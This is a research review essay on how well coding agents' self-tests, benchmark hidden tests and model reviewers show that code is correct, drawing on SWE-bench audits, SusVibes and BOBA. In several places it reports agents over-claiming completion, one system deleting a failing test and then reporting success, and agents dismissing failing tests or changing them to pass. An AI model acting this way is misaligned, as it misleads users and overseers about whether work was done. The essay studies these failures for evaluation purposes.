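Knowing whether an agent ran tests is almost useless for judging its code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents ran tests in 99.7% of the 600 sampled requests, and half of the requests failed their hidden tests. It is more useful to know whether a passing test would have failed if the code were wrong. For example, a test that `kernS("x + 1")` returns `x + 1` would pass with or without a fix for the reported crash.

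In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) checked this for individual commands. They had GPT-5.6 Sol repair 110 bugs, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from a collection of newer issues. Each time the agent ran a check after its first edit to the program, their system saved the code and separated the agent's test files from its fix. It then ran the same check on the old code, the agent's current code and the developers' fix.

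Across 643 runs, the agent made 3,730 checks. Of these, 797 did not pass. Another 370 passed but could not be compared, for example because the test needed a function that existed only in the agent's patch. A further 15 passed but gave different results when repeated. The remaining 2,548 passes fall into four groups.

| Old code | Developers' fix | What the pass was evidence of | Checks | Share |
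|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | The agent fixed behaviour that the developers also fixed | 1,007 | 39.5% |
| fails | fails | The agent changed the behaviour, but in a way the developers' fix did not | 370 | 14.5% |
| passes | passes | The agent did not break what the test covers | 1,141 | 44.8% |
| passes | fails | Misleading: the test favours the old behaviour over the developers' fix | 30 | 1.2% |

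The last two groups make up 46.0% of the passes. These checks would all have passed even if the agent had done nothing, so they gave no evidence that it had fixed the bug. Most were still worth running to guard against regressions.

In the standard setting, 23.8% of runs ended with a submitted patch and passing checks, none of which would have failed on the old code. In these runs, the agent could truthfully report that its tests had passed even though it had never tested the repair. In 72.9% of runs, at least one passing check distinguished the new code from the old.

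A test can fail on the old code, pass on the agent's patch, and still be a poor measure of correctness. The developers' fix would have failed more than a quarter of the checks that fit this pattern. Some of these checks probably required details specific to the agent's solution, such as a particular error message.

Xu and Wu found that the quality of the evidence in a run helped predict whether the run had solved its task. Their first statistical model used only general facts about the tasks, and it ranked a solved run above an unsolved one 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. A second model that also used the quality of the evidence did so 69% of the time. This is an association, and it could partly arise because some bugs are easy both to test and to fix.

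### Telling the agent what its pass means

Any agent has access to the old code, so a scaffold can compare a check's results on the old and new code during the work without knowing the right fix. Xu and Wu tested two further conditions. In one, the scaffold responded to passing checks with a general reminder that a pass may cover only part of the issue. In the other, it ran the check on the old code, which took a median of 11 seconds per run, and told the agent whether the check passed there too.

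| Condition | Submitted with only uninformative passes | At least one informative pass | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 23.8% | 72.9% | 65.9% |
| General reminder | 21.4% | 75.8% | 66.0% |
| Result on the old code | 13.6% | 83.2% | 66.8% |

Reporting the result on the old code reduced the share of submissions without relevant evidence by 7.8 percentage points compared with the reminder (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9), with the two sources of tasks weighted equally. Xu and Wu had decided in advance that a 10-point effect would matter in practice, but it's unclear from the data whether the true effect is that large.

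The agents gathered better evidence but did not detectably solve more bugs, possibly because many patches were already right and the new tests only confirmed them. In other runs, the agent may have written a test that failed on the old code but covered only one example of the problem, so a partial fix could still pass.

The benefit also varied with the model and scaffold. On a subset of 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra submitted with only uninformative passes in 40.5% of runs, compared with 18.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reminder alone reduced Terra's rate by 7.5 percentage points, and adding the result on the old code had no detectable further benefit. When a different scaffold made Sol plan and verify its work before submitting, its rate was 8.3% without any message. These smaller comparisons are imprecise, and both models come from OpenAI.

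## How sound are the hidden tests used as the standard, and what do they leave out?

The false-green rates in the previous section depend on how accurate the hidden tests are. Developers usually wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so they can give the wrong result for a different one. If they reject correct code, a self-test that rightly passed counts as a false green, and if they accept wrong code, a real false green counts as a success.

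### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to exclude tasks with unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious defects in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had other problems.

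One of these tasks is to change Pylint, a program that looks for mistakes in Python code. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name. The task description never mentions that name, so a working solution without a function of that name fails before any test can run. In a SymPy task, the developers fixed three bugs at once and the tests check all three, but the task description covers only one.

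The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the sample included only tasks that models kept failing, and broken tests can cause those failures. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are defective. In June 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% were.

Some models pass such tests anyway because the fix was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

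OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a second audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), while a separate review by five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). The other 445 tasks were not reviewed as closely and may contain further defects.

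This audit found that some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers most often chose weak tests as the problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

### Tests that accept wrong code

In a task from the plotting library seaborn, agents must make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its two inputs, *x* and *y*. The developers' test has values missing from both. One agent's patch passes that test but crashes when only *x* has a missing value.

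*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found this case by having GPT-4o write extra tests and running them on both the agents' patches and the developers' fixes. When the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were too weak. The study found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tests were wrong. It also found that the program that reads the test logs could mistake a message for the name of a test. Correcting this exposed 79 patches that had wrongly counted as passes.

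*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project, searched harder for weak tests. It used GPT-5 to write tests for code that was related to each fix but that the existing tests didn't run. The model also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed every existing test, then new tests to reject them. The next table shows the results of running both projects' tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents.

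| Added tests | Patches newly rejected | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 105 (1.0%) | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 disputed tasks | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.2 points |
| SWE-ABS, all tasks | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.6 points |

With the SWE-ABS tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Scores also fell by 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, so harder tasks do not necessarily come with stronger tests. The researchers read 100 of the newly rejected patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and another 35 fixed the main case but missed other cases.

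GPT-5 saw the developers' fix when it wrote the tests, so some tests may reject other valid fixes. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests that required details of the developers' fix. The last row of the table includes these tasks with corrected tests, and the row above it excludes them.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the developers' fix converts a database password to text before passing it to another program. Twenty-five patches without this conversion passed the original test, which uses a text password, but fail the new test, which uses a non-text one. The issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't ask for support for non-text passwords, so one could call these patches wrong or only less tolerant of unusual input.

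Other audits have also found many wrong passes. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, cites TestJack, a project that refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks. TestJack kept a generated test only if the reference solution passed it. This check matters because 61.9% of the model-written tests in Rajan's own study failed on the developers' fix. However, a test that meets this requirement can still unfairly reject a different, correct solution. Weak tests also affect training, because a model can be rewarded for wrong code that passes them.

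### What evidence would establish that a patch is correct?

Even careful reviewers can't always tell whether a patch is right. Wu and colleagues describe PatchDiff, a project that examined 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Running all the developers' tests, instead of only the selected ones, exposed 68 as wrong. Generated tests showed that 260 behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. When the PatchDiff researchers examined 77 of those by hand, they judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. A bug report often doesn't specify what should happen on the input where two fixes differ.

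The audit distinguishes several kinds of evidence, each of which supports a different claim.

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A reproduction test passes | The patch fixes the example in the test | The test may cover only one example or require a detail of the developers' fix |
| Regression tests pass | The patch preserves the old behaviour they check | The tests may miss new faults, and they may not cover the reported bug |
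| The patch and the developers' fix give the same results | The two agree on the inputs tried | A difference may be a valid alternative, and the developers' fix may itself be imperfect |
| A person approves the patch | It meets the requirement as that person understands it | Reviewers disagree |

Reviewers often disagree. In one study the audit cites, professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers per patch, and all five agreed on only 118.

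Wu and colleagues recommend recording five things about any verdict on a patch:

- who wrote the tests, and whether the agent could see them or their results;
- which behaviours the tests cover;
- where the expected results came from;
- whether the tests ran as intended;
- how people settled disputed cases.

Strength in one of these doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, hidden tests are strong on the first because the agent can't adjust its code to pass them. But that doesn't help if they cover too few cases, as in the seaborn task, or if the grading program misreads the log. The scheme doesn't produce a score, and nobody has yet tested whether different reviewers would apply it the same way.

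### Would the maintainers merge it?

A project's maintainers can apply requirements that no test checks. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches written by five models for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told which patches came from people.

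The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. METR therefore scores each model relative to that 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers would accept on 34% of tasks scores 50%. On this scale, the models' acceptance scores averaged about 24 percentage points below their hidden-test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

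The half of passing patches that maintainers rejected overstates how many contain wrong code. Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke something else, but maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The agents also had no chance to revise their patches after a review, as a human contributor would. The maintainers could not run the tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

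In the same study, the maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few issues, the true share of issues with wrong rejections could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly a fifth. OpenAI's audit deliberately looked at tasks that a model often failed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

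### Working code with security holes

Functional tests mostly use inputs that an ordinary user would supply, so they can miss flaws that an attacker could exploit with unexpected inputs. For example, a document importer can unpack every normal archive correctly and still let a specially made archive write files outside the intended folder.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark that tests for both kinds of failure. It has 186 feature requests from Python projects where human developers first wrote a vulnerable version and later repaired it. The researchers removed each feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description of only what the feature should do. They then ran functional and security tests on the same patch. They validated the tests by checking that the vulnerable version passed the functional tests but failed the security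 ones, and that the repaired version passed both.

In one task, the agent had to write Django's function for checking a password. The secure version does a dummy calculation even when the password is unusable, so every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version gave the right answer but returned immediately in that case, so an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

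*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 450 tasks in seven languages, based on 150 real vulnerabilities, and tested newer models. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports a newer result on SusVibes.

| Benchmark | Agent | Passed functional tests | Passed functional and security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
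| SusVibes | OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | 28.5% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Six agents, lowest to highest | 73.6–91.3% | 16.4–25.1% |

The newer agents write working code much more often, but most of that code is still vulnerable. Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, at 25.1%. Every task involves a feature that somebody had already implemented insecurely and a flaw that functional tests have been shown to miss, so these rates don't describe ordinary programming.

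Warning the agent about security weaknesses helped only a little on SusVibes. SWE-agent scored 11.8% with a general reminder to consider security and 15.1% when told the exact type of weakness, but the share of its patches that passed the functional tests fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. General security advice helped more in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), where it substantially improved the security of new server programs written by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. The same agents wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure.

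Security tests can also be wrong. Many of the existing tests that the Last Secure Code Benchmark started from searched the program's text, so a patch could sometimes pass by adding certain comments. The benchmark replaced these with tests that attack the running program. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) compared such attacks with static analysis, which looks for flaws without running the code. The two methods disagreed on 36.8% of 28,984 programs that worked correctly. Variations on the attacks also broke 7.3% of the programs that had withstood the original ones, so passing one attack test doesn't prove that code is secure.

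### Which way do these flaws push the false-green rate?

The two kinds of error pull in opposite directions. Let *f* be the reported share of green self-tests whose code fails the hidden tests. Let *v* be the share of those failures where the code was in fact right, and *u* the share of hidden-test passes where the code was in fact wrong. Then

true share of green self-tests on wrong code = *f*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *f*)*u*

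In Ahmed and Shinnar's experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *f* was 21.8%. If *u* is 19.8%, as the SWE-ABS tests suggest, and *v* is about 4%, as in METR's small check, the true share is about 36%. If half of the SWE-ABS rejections were unfair, the true share would still be about 29%, and the reported rate would be too high only if more than a third of the hidden-test failures were correct code. These figures are rough because the three studies used different patches.

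The two kinds of error are closer to balancing in the feature benchmark, where *f* was 47.3%. With *u* at 10%, wrong rejections would cancel out wrong acceptances if they made up 11% of the failures. Wang and colleagues checked 60 failures and found that every failed expectation had a basis in the specifications or existing code, which suggests that wrong rejections were less common than that.

Flaws in the hidden tests can move the measured likelihood ratio in either direction. Random errors move it towards 1, which makes self-tests seem less informative than they are. Bugs that both the hidden tests and the self-tests miss make self-tests seem more informative than they are. For example, if the agent and the developers both test a password function only with text, a function that fails on other inputs passes both sets of tests, and the self-test result is counted as correct.

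On balance, the reported rates probably understate how often an agent's own tests pass on wrong code, and they understate it much more if insecure code counts as wrong. Of the SusVibes patches by SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet that passed the functional tests, 79.3% had security vulnerabilities. If the agent's own tests had also passed on any of these vulnerable patches, a study that relied only on the functional tests would have counted that result as correct.

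## What happens when nobody checks an agent's claim that it is done?

If nobody tests the code independently, the user's only evidence that it works is that the agent handed it over. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured how reliable that evidence is. Four models attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, five times each, in mini-SWE-agent, and hidden tests graded every submitted patch.

| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs with a correct patch | Tasks with five submissions, all wrong |
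|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, but only 44% of its patches were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted least often and still succeeded more often than GPT-5. Some of its runs went unfinished because it got stuck, not because it decided against submitting. In all five runs of one task from the plotting library matplotlib, it repeated the same search and reading commands until it reached the 250-step limit. Users can at least tell from an unfinished run that something went wrong.

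Running the task again would often not reveal that a patch is wrong. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a wrong patch in all five runs, and these tasks account for 68% of its failed runs. In one of them, Astropy silently converted certain data to another type when a user added it to a table. The developers' fix removed the conversion. In all five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the conversion and added a warning, and GPT-5 misread the task in the same way.

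Mehta reports that the wrong patches for such a task were much more alike than patches for unrelated tasks, and concludes that the models repeat the same misreading. Unrelated tasks are a weak baseline, because two attempts at one bug tend to edit the same file even if they misunderstand the bug in different ways. Every model failed the same eight tasks in every run. Some of these may have faulty hidden tests, which OpenAI's audit found in many of the benchmark's hardest tasks.

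GPT-5's success rate stayed at 44% when a prompt made it write and run a failing test before its first edit. The number of tasks with five wrong submissions fell only from 19 to 16.

In a further experiment on ten of the tasks, Mehta applied the developers' fix before giving the agent the original bug report, so the right response was to change nothing. All four models edited the code anyway in most runs, at rates from 60% for GPT-5, the only model that often left the code alone, to 90%. An agent that ran a good reproduction test before editing would have seen it pass, a sign that there might be nothing to fix. Mehta counts any edit as an error and doesn't report how many edits broke working code, so some may have been harmless.

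### Three ways a claim can be false

Submitting a patch implies that it works, but agents also make explicit claims in their final messages. A message that the task is done and the tests pass can be false or misleading in three ways:

- The agent ran its checks, they passed, and the message reports them accurately, but the code is wrong. This is a sincere mistake.
- A check failed, and the message leaves the failure out.
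- The message reports a check that the agent never ran.

Comparing the agent's message with the log of its commands can expose a failure it left out or a check it made up. If the agent is sincerely mistaken, the log will match the message, so somebody has to test the code independently to find the mistake.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with the results of hidden tests. Dhuri built 20 small web applications, each with a three-step task, and gave them to Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (with a DeepSeek model). In some runs, the project contained a 278-word file of coding rules. Dhuri counted a final message as an over-claim if it said the work was complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

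Dhuri confirmed 11 over-claims in the main experiment's 504 steps, all from the 36 steps in which Codex CLI had the rules file. One rule required an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request, for any operation a client might retry. Codex CLI added this requirement to operations where the task hadn't asked for it. Its own tests passed, but the hidden tests failed because they never send a key.

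These over-claims were unintentional and may not have been mistakes at all. The rules file told agents to implement exactly what the task asked, but also to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, and the hidden tests follow Dhuri's own reading. With the file, Codex CLI's score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 percentage points. The 11 over-claims come from only four applications, because the requirement added in the first step carried over to later steps.

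How often an agent over-claims also depends on how it words its messages. Codex CLI claimed completion in 74 of 108 steps, but Claude Code did so in only 18 of 180, so by this measure Claude Code had far fewer chances to make a false claim.

In a separate set of tasks, a project file recommended a package that didn't exist, and two agents reported the problem differently. In one task, Codex CLI used the package and reported that it had implemented both functions, but added that its own tests failed because the package was missing. Dhuri counts this as an over-claim, though a careful reader of the message would have known that something was wrong. In another task, Claude Code began its message by saying that it had not implemented the functions, and asked for a decision.

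The test-repair system that Lee studied was less open. It deleted a failing test and then reported the work as complete. The next section covers another case, false hand-off reports in a study of an Angular library.

### Twenty requests without feedback

A false claim does more damage when later work depends on the code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, from November 2026, measures this with a benchmark, BOBA-Bench. The two researchers, both Amazon employees, divided the histories of 140 Python projects into successive changes, each with new tests, and arranged these into 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request is for the next change that the developers made.

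The agent starts each request in a fresh conversation. It receives a description of the change and the project as the previous request left it, but it has no memory of earlier requests and isn't told that the requests form a chain. When it submits its code, hidden tests check the new behaviour and everything that earlier requests established. The agent never sees the results, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass. A request that fails its own hidden tests is called a silent miss.

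Language models wrote the descriptions from the hidden tests, using the developers' messages and bug reports as background. The descriptions name the functions that the tests call and state the behaviour they check, so agents probably received clearer instructions than most users give. But a description could still omit something the tests require. Three models checked every description against the tests, and no person has reviewed the descriptions yet. Model judges examined the 4,787 failed requests from the agents' first attempts and attributed 795 (17%) to tests that were stricter than the description or contradicted it.

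Ten models attempted each chain eight times in mini-SWE-agent. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test, even if the agent broke something and later repaired it. A chain counts as clean if every request also passed when the agent submitted it and no later request broke a passing test.

| Model | Chains complete | Clean chains | Requests complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 84.0% |
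| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 66.2% |

On average, the models completed 51% of the chains and kept about 40% clean. Wang and colleagues found a similar fall over successive stages of a feature. The simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, doesn't seem to be the cause. Four models also attempted 58 of the chains in Codex CLI and two other scaffolds, and none completed more than it had in mini-SWE-agent.

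### What the single-request rates measure

The paper contrasts the 51% with two much higher rates for single requests, which measure different things.

The first figure is 95%, which the abstract gives for requests "taken one at a time" without further definition. It is close to the average of about 94.5% for models completing one request on top of the developers' own code. That experiment covered only points in a chain that a model had also reached with its own correct code, sometimes after retries. This excluded 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model, and those were probably the harder ones.

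The other figure, 66% to 84%, is from the last column of the table. It covers requests inside the chains, where the agent builds on its own code and a request counts as incomplete while any test from an earlier request still fails. One unrepaired mistake can therefore make many later requests in a row count as failures, even if their new features work. At the twentieth request, the models passed that request's own tests in 84% to 94% of chains, but 29% to 55% of those chains still had a failing test from an earlier request.

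The fall from 95% to 51% doesn't by itself show that one mistake causes others. If an agent had a 5% chance of failing each request, independently of the rest, its chance of completing 20 in a row without a failure would be

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36

This is close to the share of clean chains. The researchers found that the chance of a first failure stayed roughly constant along a chain, and compounding it over 20 requests predicted each model's share of clean chains to within three percentage points. Finding out whether a mistake harms later work requires comparing results for the same request on correct and incorrect code.

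### The agent's code or its mistakes?

By the tenth request, the agent is working on code that it wrote itself and that may contain mistakes. Both the agent's authorship of the code and any mistakes in it could make the next request harder. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* uses three comparisons to separate the two effects.

To measure the effect of who wrote the existing code, the researchers gave a model the same request on two correct versions of the project. One was written by the developers and the other by the model itself, which had retried each earlier request until its code passed the hidden tests. Across eleven models, the success rate averaged about one percentage point lower on the model's own code. The difference was statistically clear for three models, at three to four points. Agents' code was therefore nearly as good to build on as the developers', at least in projects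 where an agent could pass the tests for every earlier request.

To measure how mistakes affect later requests, the researchers compared requests that followed a silent miss with requests that followed a success. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so an old failure could not count twice. The five models in this experiment failed 4% to 17% of requests after a success and 22% to 30% after a silent miss.

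Part of that gap arises because misses tend to occur in difficult parts of a project, where the next request is difficult too. The researchers therefore had three of the models each attempt the requests that had followed its own misses, but on the developers' correct code.

| Next request's failure rate | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a success | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
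| After a silent miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Same requests as after a miss, on the developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |

The last two rows give the fairest estimate of the harm done by a mistake, 9 to 19 percentage points. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a large part of the original gap came from harder requests. Claude Fable 5's difference of 8.7 points is also too imprecise to rule out no effect. The developers' code differs from the agent's in authorship as well as correctness, but authorship made little difference in the other comparison, so the mistakes probably cause most of the harm.

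Unnoticed mistakes also accumulate. The odds of failing a request were 1.7 to 2.3 times as high for each additional earlier failure still in the code. The earlier failures may not have caused the later ones, because code with many failures tends to belong to projects the agent was already finding hard.

### How an agent undoes its own work

In 44% of the chains' first failures, the agent broke something that had worked before, usually behaviour that an earlier request in the same chain had asked for.

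One chain of requests comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. The eighth request asked for three decorators, which are lines placed above a function to change how the program treats it. Each one had to register the function as a command, even when used alone. GPT-5.6 Sol did this correctly. The ninth request asked for the decorators to work together on one function and didn't mention using one alone. The agent, working in a new conversation, searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve. It found that the latest commit had added the decorators and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It then changed two of them so that they no longer registered a command when used alone.

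The agent tested the combined form, ran the project's tests for that part of the library and reported that all 41 passed. The new request's hidden test passed too, but two tests from the eighth request failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

The benchmark's design made this mistake easier to make. The hidden tests never enter the project, and the agent is told not to modify tests, so the project had no test for a lone decorator that could have caught the mistake. In ordinary development, tests from earlier work usually stay in the repository. In a related experiment, leaving the developers' tests for earlier requests in the project raised the next request's success rate by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.

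An outdated test can also lead an agent to break working code. Another chain used lkml, a library that converts data into a text format. The second and third requests required output with a name followed directly by a bracket, and Claude Fable 5 wrote code that produced it. Two of the project's older tests still required a colon after the name, because their updated versions were among the hidden tests. While working on the fourth request, the agent saw these two tests fail and confirmed that they had failed before its edits. It then put the colon back to make them pass and reported "All 87 tests pass". The report was accurate, but the change had broken the behaviour that the second and third requests required.

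### What agents checked before submitting

The two examples are sincere mistakes, which appear to be common in the logs. Agents ran a test program before 97% of the 55,487 submissions in their first attempts. Of all submissions, 8.6% failed their own hidden tests, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing test run. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.04 for a passing test run, even lower than in the feature benchmark.

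An appendix examines 600 submissions by five models, half silent misses and half correct. The submissions come from earlier runs in which a single conversation lasted for the whole chain. The analysis applies fixed text-matching rules to the agents' commands and messages.

| Before submitting, the agent | Silent misses | Correct submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran any test | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Ran the project's own test suite | 85.0% | 80.0% |
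| Saw a test fail at some point | 76.7% | 62.3% |
| Ended with a passing test run | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Claimed success | 79.3% | 69.7% |
| Ended with a passing run and claimed success | 61.3% | 49.7% |

Wrong submissions were slightly more likely than correct ones to end with a passing test run, although that difference could be due to chance. They were also more likely to come with a claim of success, but most of that difference came from Claude Fable 5. Running the project's whole test suite did not help distinguish wrong code from correct code either. In half of the wrong submissions that ended with a passing run and a success claim, the last run covered the whole suite.

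In 184 of the 300 misses, the agent's last test run passed and it claimed success, which fits a sincere mistake. In at least 43, a test that later failed in grading was also failing when it last appeared in the agent's output, so the agent had evidence of the fault before it submitted. The true count for this second group may be higher, because agents often print only a summary of their test results.

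The appendix doesn't report whether the agents' final messages mentioned the failures in these 43 cases, so we can't tell how many were concealed. An agent may also have had a reason to dismiss the failure. In the lkml chain, the failing tests really were out of date, and the agent would have done better to leave them failing. But Wang and colleagues found that agents usually explain such failures away without checking the explanation.

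Agents rarely skipped testing altogether, but an agent that ran some tests could still claim others that it never ran. The rules didn't compare messages with logs in enough detail to measure how often this happened.

### Asking another model to review the code

A second agent might catch errors that an agent misses in its own work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. Each wrong implementation was matched with a correct one by the same model for the same request. The reviewer wasn't told which model had written the code. It could write and run tests, and had to accept or reject each implementation.

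The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They failed in opposite ways, as these four show.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Both versions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

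Most of the models accepted nearly everything. The three GPT models rejected much more of the code, but they rejected about as many correct implementations as wrong ones. Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, was only about 1.2 times as likely to approve correct code as wrong code. The GPT models also accepted 68% to 82% of their own mistakes, but only 37% to 52% of the other models' mistakes. A reviewer could therefore favour its own code without knowing who wrote it, perhaps because it misread the request in the same way both times.

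The test was hard because an agent had already submitted every wrong implementation as finished, so most of the mistakes its own tests could catch were gone. Some of the code may also have counted as wrong only because a hidden test was too strict, which no reviewer could have known.

### One message that the work is wrong

The last experiment gave agents the external feedback they had lacked. After each of the first 19 requests, if any hidden test from the chain's requests was failing, the agent received a message that external verification had failed, with no details. The agent then had one chance to repair its work, in a fresh conversation with the same request, before the next request arrived.

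With the messages, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, based on one attempt per chain in each condition. The gain ranged from 1.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22.1 for GLM-5.3 and was statistically clear for seven of the ten models. In the five-model runs, starting a new conversation without the message did not improve results for the three models tested this way, so the agents benefited from the information, not the fresh start.

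The repairs also broke passing tests. With the messages, the agent broke at least one in an average of 41% of chains, compared with 35% without them, and the share rose for every model, by 3 to 9 percentage points. The agent had to repair code that it had written but no longer had in memory. The extra rounds also added 47 to 294 model calls per chain.

Repairing a miss seemed to remove most of its harm to later work. In the five-model runs, agents failed 3% to 12% of requests after a repaired miss, close to the rates after a success, and 23% to 31% after a miss they couldn't repair. Repair may not explain the whole difference, because the misses that agents could repair may have been less serious.

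Naming the failing tests helped much more than repeating the message. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 16.8% of its misses after one bare message, 28.8% after up to four, and 44.5% after a single message that named the failing tests. The corresponding rates for GPT-6.1 Sol were 12.6%, 14.4% and 37.1%. Agents that were given the names also changed more code and broke passing tests more often.

In practice, a user who tries out a feature can send a similar message but will miss some faults and report others that don't exist. The researchers imitated false reports on 100 chains by rejecting some correct submissions at random. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 69% of these chains without messages and 76% with accurate ones. It completed 71% when one in ten correct submissions was also rejected, and 67% when half were. With only 100 chains, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the false rejections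 sometimes led the agent to break working code.

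## What happens when the agent can see the tests it will be judged by?

Agents repaired more of their mistakes when they learned which hidden tests had failed. The next step would be to let an agent run the judging tests itself, without limit, which would supply expected values that don't depend on its own reading of the task. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the developers' tests for earlier requests helped agents by catching regressions and revealing names and conventions that the next request relied on.

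But a test suite covers only part of what a user wants. Someone who asks for a database expects any sensible query to work, while the suite may try a few dozen. An agent that works until the suite passes gets failure messages only about behaviours the suite tests. It can end up treating a passing suite as the whole task, even if the tests are correct and it never tampers with them.

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that 5.6% to 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed a hidden one, depending on the method. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was supposed to revise its programs after any visible failure. All 55 of its programs in one collection passed the visible tests at the first attempt, so it revised none of them, and five failed the hidden tests.

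### Rebuilding a table component

A 2026 experiment shows how visible tests can change what an agent builds. Two agents had to rebuild the table component from Microsoft's Fluent UI, a collection of parts for web pages, as a library for the Angular framework that other programmers could reuse. The original component is written for the React framework and lets users sort and select rows and resize columns. Its source code served as the specification. Both agents ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and one with GPT-5.5.

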